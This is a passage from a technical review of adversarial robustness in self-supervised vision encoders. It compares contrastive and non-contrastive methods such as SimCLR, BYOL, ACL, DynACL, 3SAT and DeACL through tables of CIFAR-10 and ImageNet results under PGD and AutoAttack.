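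| Model | Negatives? | Clean | Average, image-specific | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Carlini–Wagner | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | Yes | 74.57 | 34.04 | 42.56 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 3.15 |
| SimCLR | Yes | 68.90 | 26.63 | 26.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 4.22 |
| Barlow Twins | No | 71.20 | 33.14 | 42.60 | 1.19 | 0.18 | 4.44 |
| VICReg | No | 71.26 | 33.12 | 42.60 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 4.49 |
| BYOL | No | 74.57 | 32.86 | 39.82 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
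| SwAV | No | 75.27 | 27.87 | 26.73 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.99 |
| DINO | No | 75.28 | 27.28 | 25.85 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Supervised | – | 76.13 | 31.39 | 35.39 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

In their introduction, Çağatan and colleagues credit non-contrastive methods with particular resistance to image-specific attacks. Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL fit this claim, each averaging over six points more than SimCLR. But MoCoV3, which is contrastive, did best, and the non-contrastive SwAV and DINO barely beat SimCLR. The two families average nearly the same, at 30.85% for the five non-contrastive models and 30.34% for the two contrastive ones. When they discuss these results, Çağatan and colleagues also reject a simple division between the families.

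Design choices other than negative examples had larger effects. Across all 34 attacks, the first version of MoCo lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. All three use negatives, yet they differ more than the eight models in the table, which lost between 46% and 57%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the second version's multi-layer projection head and the third version's predictor, which resembles BYOL's, although other settings also changed.

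The 2025 study presents its findings as contradicting those of Gupta and colleagues, but both studies found that SimCLR resists PGD less well than a supervised model. The studies differ on MoCoV3 and DINO largely because Gupta and colleagues tested those methods only with vision transformers. In the 2025 tests, DINO lost 42% of its accuracy with a ViT-B transformer and MoCoV3 lost 51%. With ResNet-50, DINO lost more than MoCoV3, 55% compared with 46%.

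Çağatan and colleagues measured distances within and between classes in these encoders on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This bears directly on the false-negative argument, because the ratio that Gupta and colleagues relied on did not predict which encoder was more robust. However, eight models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Whether SimCLR or BYOL is more robust also depends on the dataset. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, SimCLR kept 24.3% on ImageNet and BYOL kept 39.4%. When the same frozen encoders were given new linear classifiers for CIFAR-10, SimCLR kept 37.9% and BYOL kept 31.0%. Every model lost 73–78% of its score in image segmentation and 75–85% in object detection. VICReg, one of the better models in classification, lost 84% in detection.

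### Why an early lead need not last

The rankings above depend on weak attacks. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, no model kept more than 1.2% accuracy under PGD. BYOL kept 0.02% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. Under Square Attack, SimCLR was slightly ahead of BYOL, with 4.22% accuracy compared to 2.62%.

This is hard to see in the averages because they include attacks that have very little effect. Changing a single pixel left BYOL's accuracy at 72.50%, close to its clean accuracy. The averages also include PGD at 0.25/255 twice, with 20 steps and with 40, although the scores are nearly identical.

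A lead at such small budgets is weak evidence about the results of adversarial training at 8/255. Suppose an image needs a perturbation of 0.2/255 to fool one encoder and 0.3/255 to fool another. A test at 0.25/255 separates the two perfectly, but to withstand 8/255 the first must become 40 times as resistant and the second about 27 times. Adversarial training has to produce nearly all of that resistance. Its success depends on the training attack and on avoiding collapse, and a test of the finished encoder doesn't measure either factor.

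Even ordinary fine-tuning can erase the ranking. With frozen encoders, the rank correlation between vulnerability to image-specific attacks on ImageNet and on new datasets was 0.79. After Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole networks, it fell to 0.12, although the correlation for universal perturbations stayed at 0.88. Training against attacks could reorder the encoders at least as much. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since SimSiam and the reimplemented BYORL ended up below RoCL and ACL, despite BYOL's early lead over SimCLR on ImageNet.

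### Robustness measured without labels

A linear classifier affects all of these scores. Petrov and Kwiatkowska avoided its influence by measuring how far attacks move the representations. In addition to breakaway and overlap risk, they report how often an attacked image's nearest clean neighbour is still its original. In the last two columns, a displacement of 99.90% means an untargeted attack moved the typical image's representation further than the distance between 99.90% of random pairs. The attack budget for those columns is about 13/255.

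| Encoder | Breakaway risk (%) | Overlap risk (%) | Nearest neighbour correct (%) | Displacement, 5 steps (%) | Displacement, 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.039 | 45.61 | 0.10 | 43.65 | 99.90 |
| SimSiam | 0.146 | 40.72 | 0.00 | 72.55 | 99.90 |
| MoCoV2 | 0.254 | 91.80 | 0.00 | 65.10 | 99.90 |
| MoCoV2, trained on targeted attacks | 0.049 | 0.00 | 17.00 | 0.00 | 75.35 |
| MoCoV2, trained on untargeted attacks | 0.001 | 0.00 | 35.60 | 0.00 | 30.35 |
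| MoCoV2, trained on contrastive-loss attacks | 0.000 | 0.00 | 64.40 | 0.00 | 3.40 |

None of the six self-supervised encoders trained without attacks was best on every measure. SimCLR had a lower breakaway risk than SimSiam but a slightly higher overlap risk. Its 29-point advantage under a five-step attack disappeared at 50 steps. MoCoV2's overlap risk was twice SimCLR's, although both methods use negative examples.

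A short period of adversarial fine-tuning affected robustness far more than the choice of encoder did. Petrov and Kwiatkowska write that their worst adversarially trained model beat the best standard one on every measure, but standard SimCLR had a lower breakaway risk, at 0.039% compared with 0.049%. Of the three adversarially trained encoders, the most robust was trained with attacks on the contrastive loss, which includes negatives, and the least robust with attacks aimed at a single other image. TARO's benefit for SimSiam therefore may not carry over to encoders that already learn from negatives. The most robust encoder was less accurate, at 57% compared with 60% for the other two.

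These measures can make an encoder look safer than it is. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tried to make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, and dogs for cats, by attacking only its encoder. With 50 steps, 76.43% of attempts succeeded against the original MoCoV2 and 71.89% against the most robust version, even though overlap risk was 91.80% for the original and zero for the robust version. They add that the successful perturbations became easier for a person to notice.

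### Do the representations become alike after adversarial training?

If adversarial training leads different losses to similar representations, early differences should matter less. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, tested whether it does for contrastive, supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised learning. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of features are.

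In networks trained normally, clean and attacked images produced very different features, especially near the output, and the upper layers of networks trained with different losses had little in common. Adversarial training increased both kinds of similarity. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that robust networks converge towards a "universal set" of representations, whatever the learning method. They did not test BYOL, SimSiam or any other non-contrastive method, so the conclusion may not apply to that family.

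The convergence was also incomplete. In the contrastive encoder, the similarity between clean and attacked features dipped in the middle layers, and full adversarial fine-tuning with labels reduced the dip and improved robustness. With the encoder frozen, the contrastive model kept 11.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 32.52% for supervised adversarial training. The contrastive model's accuracy is far below ACL's usual 36–39% under the stricter AutoAttack, perhaps because training lasted only 200 epochs. The same encoder kept 65.88% when the attack raised the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss, which is another sign that attacks without labels can overestimate robustness.

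### Weighing helpful and harmful negatives

In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) measured a helpful and a harmful effect of negatives within adversarial training. They modified AdvCL in two ways. One change gives more weight to negatives that resemble the image, including attacked views of other images. The other uses an assumed share of images per class to estimate how much of the repulsion comes from false negatives, then subtracts that amount. The table shows how removing each change affects results on CIFAR-10, with PGD as the test attack.

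| Version | Clean, standard linear (%) | Robust, standard linear (%) | Robust, full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 81.34 | 52.96 | 54.07 |
| Without the correction for false negatives | 81.52 | 51.61 | 54.01 |
| Without the extra weight on similar negatives | 76.93 | 50.01 | 52.60 |

In standard linear evaluation, giving more weight to similar negatives raised robust accuracy by 2.95 points, and correcting for false negatives raised it by 1.35. After full fine-tuning, the correction made almost no difference. Similar negatives are the most likely to be false, so the correction limits the harm that the extra weight could do, and the two changes work best together.

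Yu and colleagues also show that negatives do not always prevent collapse. In one variant of contrastive training, they held the attacked view's representation fixed and let only the clean view's move towards it. The representations of all the images collapsed to a single point, although the loss still contained negatives. When both views could move but the clean view moved less, the collapse did not occur, and robustness was higher than when both moved equally.

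The harm from false negatives appears small once training includes attacks. Correcting for them added 1.35 points in this experiment and 1.5 to 2.3 points in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, while ACL led SimSiam by 11.56 points under AutoAttack. False negatives cannot explain that lead, because they lower the scores of contrastive methods. Removing them would probably widen the lead slightly.

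## How much of the difference comes from image augmentation rather than from the family?

Kim, Ha and colleagues found that RoCL and ACL did better than SimSiam and BYORL. A difference in augmentation alone cannot explain this, because all four methods attack strongly augmented views. Strong augmentation could still harm non-contrastive methods more, because their attack uses only the other view of the same image as a reference, and random cropping and recolouring make that reference arbitrary.

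Later methods in both families changed the augmentation, with large effects. DynACL, which is contrastive, gained 7.42 points of AutoAttack accuracy over ACL on CIFAR-10, mainly by weakening its augmentation and reweighting its losses during training. 3SAT, which is non-contrastive, attacks only unaugmented images, and its reported scores are higher than DynACL's.

### Why strong augmentation helps learning but hurts robustness

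Photographs of two different dogs may look quite unlike each other even when tight crops of them look very similar. Training pulls together crops of the same photograph, so these similar crops indirectly draw the two dogs together as well. Weak augmentation rarely produces such similar crops, so training does little to cluster images of the same class. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* gives this explanation, and in its experiments clean accuracy fell as the augmentation became weaker.

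At test time, however, the attacker perturbs the whole image. The earlier AdvCL method was designed to remove this mismatch between training and testing. The DynACL paper measured it with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ. Supervised adversarial training normally uses only flips and slightly shifted crops. The usual self-supervised augmentations put the training images about six times as far from the test images as these milder ones do.

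The paper also reports the smallest distance between images of different classes. If two images differ by less than 16/255 in every pixel value, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can then get both right. No two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are that close under supervised augmentation, but under self-supervised augmentation the smallest distance is almost zero. This is probably because some photographs contain patches of pure black or white, and a tight crop can fall entirely inside one. But the smallest distance comes from only the closest pair among millions of crops, so a few blank crops would be enough to produce it.

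The paper also proves an upper bound on the test loss that grows with the distance between augmented and test images. The loss can be low even when this bound is high, so the theorem does not support the paper's conclusion that a very large distance guarantees poor results.

The most direct evidence comes from training ACL at different augmentation strengths $s$. At $s=1$, a crop may cover as little as 10% of the image, colour changes affect 80% of views, and 20% of views are converted to greyscale. At $s=0$, only horizontal flips remain. Halving the strength from $s=1$ to $s=0.5$, without changing the loss function, raised ACL's AutoAttack accuracy in standard linear evaluation by 4.17 points, from 37.62% to 41.79%. The paper describes $s=0.5$ as a good compromise between robustness and clean accuracy.

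Strong augmentation also hurt supervised adversarial training in these experiments, so the problem is not specific to contrastive losses. But Zhang, Tang and Cao found that strong augmentation can help when representation learning and adversarial training happen in separate stages.

### DynACL: strong augmentation first, weak augmentation later

DynACL starts at full strength, so that the encoder can learn useful features, and then weakens the augmentation step by step. In epoch $t$ of $T$, the strength is

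$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\frac{K}{T}.$$

With $T=1000$ and $K=50$, it falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs and ends at 0.05. DynACL also shifts weight from ACL's loss on clean pairs, $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$, to its loss on attacked pairs, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$:

$$L=(1-w(t))\,L_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1+w(t))\,L_{\mathrm{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\tfrac23\,(1-s(t)).$$

The losses on clean and attacked pairs have equal weight at first. In the last 50 epochs, the loss on attacked pairs has about four and a half times the weight of the loss on clean pairs.

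DynACL borrows the stop-gradient and the second network from BYOL, and it also changes its augmentation and loss weights during training. An ablation separates the effect of the borrowed parts from the effect of these changes. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in standard linear evaluation.

| Version | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| With changing augmentation and loss weights | 75.76 | 44.92 |
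| With stop-gradient as well | 75.00 | 45.02 |
| With the second network as well (DynACL) | 77.41 | 45.04 |

The parts from BYOL added 0.12 points of robust accuracy, while changing the augmentation and loss weights during training added 7.30. It is less clear how much of the 7.30 points came from each change, because the only experiments that hold the loss weights fixed use DynACL++, which adds a stage of training on pseudo-labels. That stage alone raised ACL to 43.24%. Adding the augmentation schedule with equal loss weights raised it to 44.81%, and also changing the weights raised it to 46.46%. The two changes contributed about equally there, but the pseudo-label stage may already have recovered some of the robustness lost to strong augmentation.

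The shape of the schedule matters little. With steps of 1, 25, 50 or 100 epochs, DynACL++ stayed between 45.77% and 46.46%, and holding the strength at 0.3 from epoch 700 on gave 45.89%. On other datasets, DynACL improved on ACL by 3.57 points (CIFAR-100) and 13.35 points (STL-10).

The schedule does not require negative examples. In experiments by Kim, Ha and colleagues, SimSiam with an untargeted attack scored 24.41%, which is 20.63 points below DynACL. Of that gap, 7.42 points correspond to improvements over ACL that a designer could also have tried on SimSiam, but nobody has reported whether SimSiam would gain as much from them.

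### 3SAT: attack the original image

Fang and colleagues went further and removed augmentation from the attack altogether. Their method, 3SAT, keeps BYOL's ordinary loss on two augmented views and adds a separate adversarial term for the original image. With $P_\theta$ for the online network's prediction and $T_\xi$ for the target network's output, as in BYORL, the loss for image $x$ with views $v$ and $v'$ is

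$$\mathcal{L}=\big[2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(P_\theta(v'),T_\xi(v))\big]+r(t)\,\big[2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(P_\theta(x+\hat\delta),T_\xi(x))\big].$$

PGD looks for the perturbation $\hat\delta$ that makes the second bracket as large as possible within the budget. The attack is untargeted, and neither the attack nor the weight update involves any other image. The weight of the adversarial term is

$$r(t)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{t-W}{E-W}\Big),$$

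where $E$ is the number of epochs and $W$ the length of a warm-up without attacks. On CIFAR-10, $W$ is zero, so the weight rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the whole run.

Without this gradual rise, training failed. An image and its attacked copy differ so little that the encoder can satisfy the adversarial term before it has learned much, by ignoring most of its input. Fang and colleagues call this a collapse, but the clean-accuracy axis in their plot of this run starts at 40%, so the encoder was probably badly degraded but still gave different outputs for different images.

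On CIFAR-100, a long warm-up before introducing attacks into training helped. AutoAttack accuracy was 24.96% without a warm-up, 28.04% with 200 epochs of it and 29.01% with 400. It was still 27.14% when the training attacks began only in epoch 800 of 1,000.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues attacked an augmented view and compared it with the other view. The adversarial loss stayed high, and the ordinary self-supervised learning also failed. They take this as evidence against attacking augmented images. However, the experiment changed two things: the attacked image was augmented, and its reference was a different view. They do not report comparing an attacked view with its own clean version, which would separate the two effects.

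3SAT takes less compute than ACL and DynACL because it attacks one image, while they attack two views. With five PGD steps, each 3SAT update takes 14 forward or backward passes by the paper's count, against 24 for DynACL. Pre-training took 14.28 hours on one GPU, about half of DynACL's 29.4.

### How believable are 3SAT's scores?

The table compares 3SAT with DynACL-AIR, the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison. All results are for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

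| Evaluation | 3SAT, clean (%) | 3SAT, AutoAttack (%) | DynACL-AIR, clean (%) | DynACL-AIR, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear | 89.14 | 49.73 | 78.08 | 45.17 |
| Adversarial linear | 88.23 | 54.81 | 77.42 | 46.01 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 93.55 | 66.79 | 82.14 | 50.60 |

Fang and colleagues compare the 66.79% with 55.54% for the best supervised ResNet-18 they cite, and suggest that self-supervised adversarial training may be the better way to make models robust. But full fine-tuning uses labels to change the encoder, so the 66.79% depends on labels. With the encoder frozen, 3SAT's best score is 54.81%, slightly below the supervised model.

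3SAT's 66.79% is also surprisingly high. After full fine-tuning, every earlier self-supervised method in the comparison scored between 45% and 51%, however much their frozen encoders differed. 3SAT exceeds that range by 16 points and beats the supervised model's clean accuracy by nearly nine points. With only 10% of the labels, it scored 60.64% after full fine-tuning.

Such a jump needs confirmation from another group. The paper gives no standard deviations and specifies the attack budget only by reference to DynACL's settings. It points to a public code repository, but there seems to be no independent replication or published criticism.

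A replication should check whether the attack budget applies to the original pixel values or to rescaled ones. Training code often divides pixel values by their standard deviation, which on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. If an attack then changes the rescaled values by 8/255, the real change is only about 2/255, and the model appears much more robust than it is. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but such a mistake would also affect the linear evaluations, so the lower figure of 49.73% could be inflated too.

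### Are separate batch-normalisation parameters necessary?

3SAT also drops the two sets of batch-normalisation parameters that ACL depended on. Xie and Yuille proposed the idea behind them, that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation in supervised training on both clean and attacked images. They separated the statistics (means and standard deviations) and the parameters (learned scales and offsets) one at a time. The first three columns of results use a budget of 8/255. Where the parameters are separate, the table shows results with the set for attacked images.

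| Separate for clean and attacked images | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 10.64 |
| Scales and offsets only | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Both | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 23.14 |

Separate scales and offsets worked nearly as well as full separation at both attack budgets. Separate statistics helped almost as much at 8/255 but much less at 16/255. The statistics for clean and attacked images were also similar. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and offsets for both, most of the large difference seen in earlier plots disappeared. Those plots had compared branches of the network with different scales and offsets, which alter the numbers that reach later layers. In a network trained only on clean images, attacks shifted the statistics about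 as much as random noise of the same size.

They propose that the network has difficulty achieving both clean accuracy and robustness, and that separate scales and offsets make it possible to achieve both. If so, a loss that makes the outputs for clean and attacked images agree should also help. At 16/255, adding such a loss to the network with shared parameters raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.48% to 23.60%, as high as with separate parameters.

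3SAT's adversarial term does something similar, because it pulls the output for an attacked image towards the output for its clean original. This may be why shared parameters work in 3SAT. When Fang and colleagues gave 3SAT separate parameters for attacked and clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack in standard linear evaluation fell from 49.73% with the shared set to 38.42% with the set for attacked images and 15.61% with the set for clean ones. Clean accuracy also fell, to 72.37% and 85.68% respectively.

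They cite an earlier study of the two-domain hypothesis as showing that separate parameters are unnecessary. As a general rule this is wrong, given the 7.03% in the table. Jiang and colleagues also lost almost 13 points after full fine-tuning when ACL shared its parameters, and ACL never compares a clean view with its own attacked version. Separate parameters seem to be dispensable when the loss already ties the two kinds of image together. (Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation at all, so for them the question doesn't arise.)

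### Why a five-step attack was enough

BYORL reached only 1.05% robust accuracy with a five-step training attack, yet 3SAT also starts from BYOL and uses five steps. Fang and colleagues did not vary the number of steps, so we can explain the difference only by comparing methods.

Augmented views alone cannot be the cause, because ACL uses five-step attacks on augmented views and still reached 36–39% accuracy under AutoAttack. ACL and 3SAT both include a loss on clean pairs, which BYORL lacks. That loss might keep the representation useful while the attack still has little effect, but it doesn't obviously prevent gradient masking. In the supervised experiments, a network trained on clean and attacked images with shared parameters had 49.75% accuracy under PGD but 7.03% under AutoAttack, a typical sign of masking.

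The choice of reference image is a more promising explanation. In BYORL, two random views usually disagree before any attack, so the loss mixes the effect of augmentation with that of the perturbation. 3SAT compares a perturbed image with the same image before the attack, so nearly all of the adversarial term comes from the perturbation, and lowering that term makes the encoder less sensitive to it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a similar agreement loss reduced the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 29 points to 10.

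Gowal and colleagues rejected a related term, which compared two outputs of the online network, because it risked collapse. In 3SAT, the clean image goes through the target network, whose output stays fixed during the weight update, and gradual weighting protects training in the early epochs. These differences probably make the term safer, but the failure without gradual weighting shows that the risk remains.

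### More crops, or a different loss?

Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, report another win for a method without explicit negative examples. They added adversarial training to EMP-SSL, which takes many crops of each image and pulls the representation of every crop towards their average. Let the columns of $Z_i$ be the representations of the $i$-th crop of every image in a batch, let $\bar Z$ be the average over the crops, and let $c$ be a constant. EMP-SSL then maximises

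$$\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{Tr}(Z_i^\top\bar Z)+\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+c\,Z_iZ_i^\top\big)\Big].$$

The paper calls this sum a loss, but both parts increase as the representation improves. The second part prevents collapse by rewarding features that vary independently.

Calling EMP-SSL non-contrastive is therefore somewhat misleading. For any matrix $Z$, $\det(I+cZZ^\top)=\det(I+cZ^\top Z)$, and the entries of $Z^\top Z$ measure the similarity between different images, so the loss term that spreads out the features also pushes different images apart. EMP-SSL resembles VICReg more than BYOL or SimSiam, and its results are weak evidence about methods with no repulsion.

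In the main comparison, EMP-SSL used 16 crops per image for 30 epochs, and SimCLR used two crops for 500 epochs. Both trained against five-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, also at 8/255, with adversarial linear evaluation. The last two rows are for models trained with free adversarial training, a shortcut that repeats each batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. Ghofrani and Jamshidi use the name CF-AMC-SSL for EMP-SSL trained this way.

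| Views and training attack | EMP-SSL, 16 views (%) | SimCLR, 2 views (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops of varying size, PGD | 28.49 | 16.81 | 11.68 |
| Patches of fixed size, PGD | 16.95 | 17.19 | −0.24 |
| Crops of varying size, free training, 3 repeats | 33.34 | 24.50 | 8.84 |
| Crops of varying size, free training, 5 repeats | 34.94 | 30.84 | 4.10 |

With fixed patches, EMP-SSL had a different loss and eight times as many views per image but no advantage, so neither the loss nor the number of views is enough to explain the 11.68 points. Each patch covers a quarter of the image, so pre-training never uses complete images, although the evaluation does. Crops of varying size can cover from 8% to 100% of the image. This fits the results of DynACL and 3SAT, in which training on images closer to the test images improved robustness.

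The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either. Over the whole run, SimCLR trained on 1,000 crops of each image and EMP-SSL on 480. Using many crops of an image in the same step may help because their average is a steadier reference than a single random crop, but the loss could also matter once the crops vary in size. Separating these effects would require a run of SimCLR with 16 crops or of EMP-SSL with two, and Ghofrani and Jamshidi report neither.

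The training attack also affects the gap. Free training with five repeats raised SimCLR by 14 points and shrank the gap by almost two thirds. With a ResNet-50, however, CF-AMC-SSL still led by eight to nine points.

All these encoders rely heavily on the adversarially trained classifier. In standard linear evaluation, EMP-SSL scored 8.95% and SimCLR 1.97%. The contrastive methods RoCL and ACL had done far better years earlier, so 16.81% is a low baseline for the contrastive family.

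EMP-SSL also has higher accuracy than SimCLR under AutoAttack (26.57% against 12.57%), but the table with these results contains errors. It lists higher accuracy for EMP-SSL at 8/255 than at 4/255, which is impossible for true robust accuracy because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows.

### What remains of the case for negative examples

If 3SAT's score in standard linear evaluation is correct, an encoder can become robust without negative examples in either the attack or the weight update. It also doesn't need an attack that targets another image, which Kim, Ha and colleagues proposed as a remedy for SimSiam. Their argument that an untargeted attack lacks a useful direction may apply mainly when the attack compares two strongly augmented views.

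3SAT scores 25 points above SimSiam with an untargeted attack, about twice ACL's lead over SimSiam. Augmentation accounts for an unknown share of those points, because 3SAT also has a clean loss, a gradually rising adversarial weight and BYOL's second network.

Negative examples could still be useful. AdvCL is the contrastive method closest to 3SAT in that it also attacks the full image. But it compares the attacked image with augmented views and trains on pseudo-labels, so we can't tell from its lower score what negatives contribute. Replacing only the first bracket of 3SAT's loss with SimCLR's loss would give a much fairer comparison, but no one appears to have published it.

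## Does the difference survive when representation learning and adversarial training are done in two stages?

Most of the difference disappears. Two-stage training first trains an ordinary self-supervised encoder, then freezes it and uses its outputs as targets for adversarially training a second encoder. On comparable tests, encoders trained on targets from BYOL or SimSiam score within about 1.5 points of those trained on targets from SimCLR. When representation learning and adversarial training were done together, ACL scored 11.56 points higher than SimSiam under AutoAttack.

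*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* introduced the two-stage method, DeACL. Its adversarial stage is the same whether the first encoder was trained with contrastive or non-contrastive learning, which makes it the closest published approach to a controlled comparison of the two.

### How DeACL works

The first stage is self-supervised learning without attacks:

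$$\min_{\theta_1}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,L_{\mathrm{SSL}}\big(\theta_1;\,t(x),\,t'(x)\big).$$

The first stage can use any self-supervised loss. The DeACL paper mostly uses SimCLR, with the usual strong augmentation and 1,000 epochs of training. DeACL then removes the projection head and freezes the encoder $f_1$, which becomes the teacher.

The second stage trains another encoder, the student $f_2$, on weakly augmented images (slightly shifted crops and flips). Let $D$ be negative cosine similarity, as in SimSiam's loss. For each image $x$, PGD looks for the perturbation that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's:

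$$\hat\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_1(x)\big).$$

It takes five steps of 2/255 within the usual budget of 8/255. The program then updates the student's weights to lower

$$D\big(f_2(x),\,f_1(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f_2(x+\hat\delta),\,f_2(x)\big).$$

The first term makes the student agree with the teacher on clean images. The second, with weight $\lambda = 2$, makes the student's output for the attacked image agree with its own output for the clean one. This form comes from TRADES, a supervised method that balances clean accuracy against robustness in the same way. According to the paper's supplement, matching the student's output for the attacked image directly to the teacher's output was less robust, with 41.50% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 45.31% for the two-term loss.

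The student starts from the teacher's weights, but this hardly matters. With random starting weights it still reached 44.63%.

Splitting the work into two stages also takes much less compute. Self-supervised learning needs perhaps ten times as many epochs as supervised learning, and a multi-step attack makes each epoch perhaps seven times slower. Doing both at once would multiply these factors and take 70 times the compute of ordinary supervised training, while doing them in turn would add them and take 17 times. DeACL needs only 100 adversarial epochs instead of the usual 1,000. The DeACL paper reports 0.45 GPU-days on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65 for ACL and 12.60 for AdvCL.

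### Robustness by type of teacher

The DeACL paper compares five teachers, keeping the second stage unchanged. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard linear evaluation.

| Teacher | Negatives? | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 80.56 | 53.97 | 46.29 |
| SimCLR | Yes | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| BYOL | No | 80.89 | 52.42 | 44.14 |
| VICReg | No | 82.10 | 50.56 | 43.65 |
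| Barlow Twins | No | 80.88 | 50.47 | 41.31 |

Both contrastive teachers do better than the other three under AutoAttack, averaging 45.80% against 43.03%. The paper concludes that contrastive teachers tend to give more robustness, possibly with slightly lower clean accuracy. But BYOL, the clearest example here of a method without negatives, is only 1.17 points behind SimCLR.

BYOL's and VICReg's deficits in robustness may reflect a tradeoff with clean accuracy. The weight $\lambda$ controls this tradeoff. With the SimCLR teacher, lowering it from 2 to 1 raised the student's clean accuracy to 81.81% and cut its AutoAttack accuracy to 41.50%. VICReg's student beats that setting on both measures, and BYOL's is about half a point above a straight line between SimCLR's two settings. If the SimCLR teacher had been tuned to match BYOL's clean accuracy, its student might therefore have been no more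 robust than BYOL's.

This does not explain the other two. Barlow Twins falls more than two points below the line, and MoCo v2 lies almost two points above it. (The line may be slightly off. The supplement gives the same 41.50% for $\lambda=1$ and for direct matching to the teacher, which could be a copying error. Under PGD, BYOL and VICReg fall slightly below the corresponding line, but by less than a point.)

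The choice of teacher within one family can matter as much as the choice of family. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) repeated DeACL on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network but a SimCLR teacher they trained themselves. Their student reached 48.15% under AutoAttack, 2.84 points above the original. That is about the size of the gap between the family averages, although a different procedure for fitting the linear classifier may also have contributed. The five-way comparison can't establish a difference of two or three points between families, because it used one teacher per method and no repeated runs were reported.

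### DAQ-SDP, and a second comparison

Zhang, Tang and Cao built on DeACL because it works with any self-supervised encoder. Their method, DAQ-SDP (Diverse Augmented Queries Self-supervised Double Perturbation), makes two changes to the second stage.

The first is more varied augmentation. The student sees each image in a weakly augmented version and in a strongly augmented one, and PGD attacks both, so there are four kinds of input. Each has its own batch-normalisation layers. With $a$ for the type of augmentation, and superscripts for the layers in use, the loss is

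$$\sum_{a\in\{\mathrm{weak},\,\mathrm{strong}\}}\Big[D\big(f_2^{a,\mathrm{clean}}(x_a),f_1(x_a)\big)+\lambda D\big(f_2^{a,\mathrm{adv}}(x_a+\hat\delta_a),f_2^{a,\mathrm{clean}}(x_a)\big)\Big].$$

The teacher has a single set of these layers. After training, the program keeps only the student's set for weakly augmented, attacked images.

The second change is to attack the weights as well as the pixels. Before each update, the method searches for a small change to the student's weights that raises the loss on weakly augmented images, then computes the update at the changed weights. This is meant to find weights whose loss stays low when they shift a little, a property that helps robustness carry over to new images in supervised adversarial training. The weight attack starts only after 60 epochs because it could disturb the learning of clean features earlier.

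Zhang, Tang and Cao tested three teachers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34 and standard linear evaluation. They also tried TARO's targeted attack in the second stage of DeACL.

| Second stage | Teacher | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL | SimCLR | 82.46 | 56.86 | 47.99 |
| | BYOL | 83.15 | 55.22 | 47.67 |
| | SimSiam | 78.40 | 57.17 | 47.20 |
| DAQ-SDP | SimCLR | 84.57 | 58.57 | 49.22 |
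| | BYOL | 85.91 | 56.53 | 49.07 |
| | SimSiam | 80.42 | 58.53 | 47.69 |
| DeACL with TARO's attack | SimCLR | 84.23 | 53.36 | 45.68 |
| | BYOL | 86.84 | 52.01 | 44.76 |
| | SimSiam | 81.71 | 52.61 | 44.46 |

SimCLR has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack in all three groups, but never by much. With DeACL, it leads BYOL by 0.32 points and SimSiam by 0.79. With DAQ-SDP, it leads them by 0.15 and 1.53. Robust accuracy varied by up to 0.35 points either way over five runs of DAQ-SDP, so SimCLR and BYOL are effectively tied with that method.

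SimSiam's 1.53-point deficit is larger than that variation, but its student also has about four points less clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the DAQ-SDP student with a SimSiam teacher still correctly classifies 59.3% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 58.2% for the student with a SimCLR teacher. As before, this measure slightly favours the weaker classifier. SimSiam's student is less accurate in general, but there is no sign that it is easier to attack.

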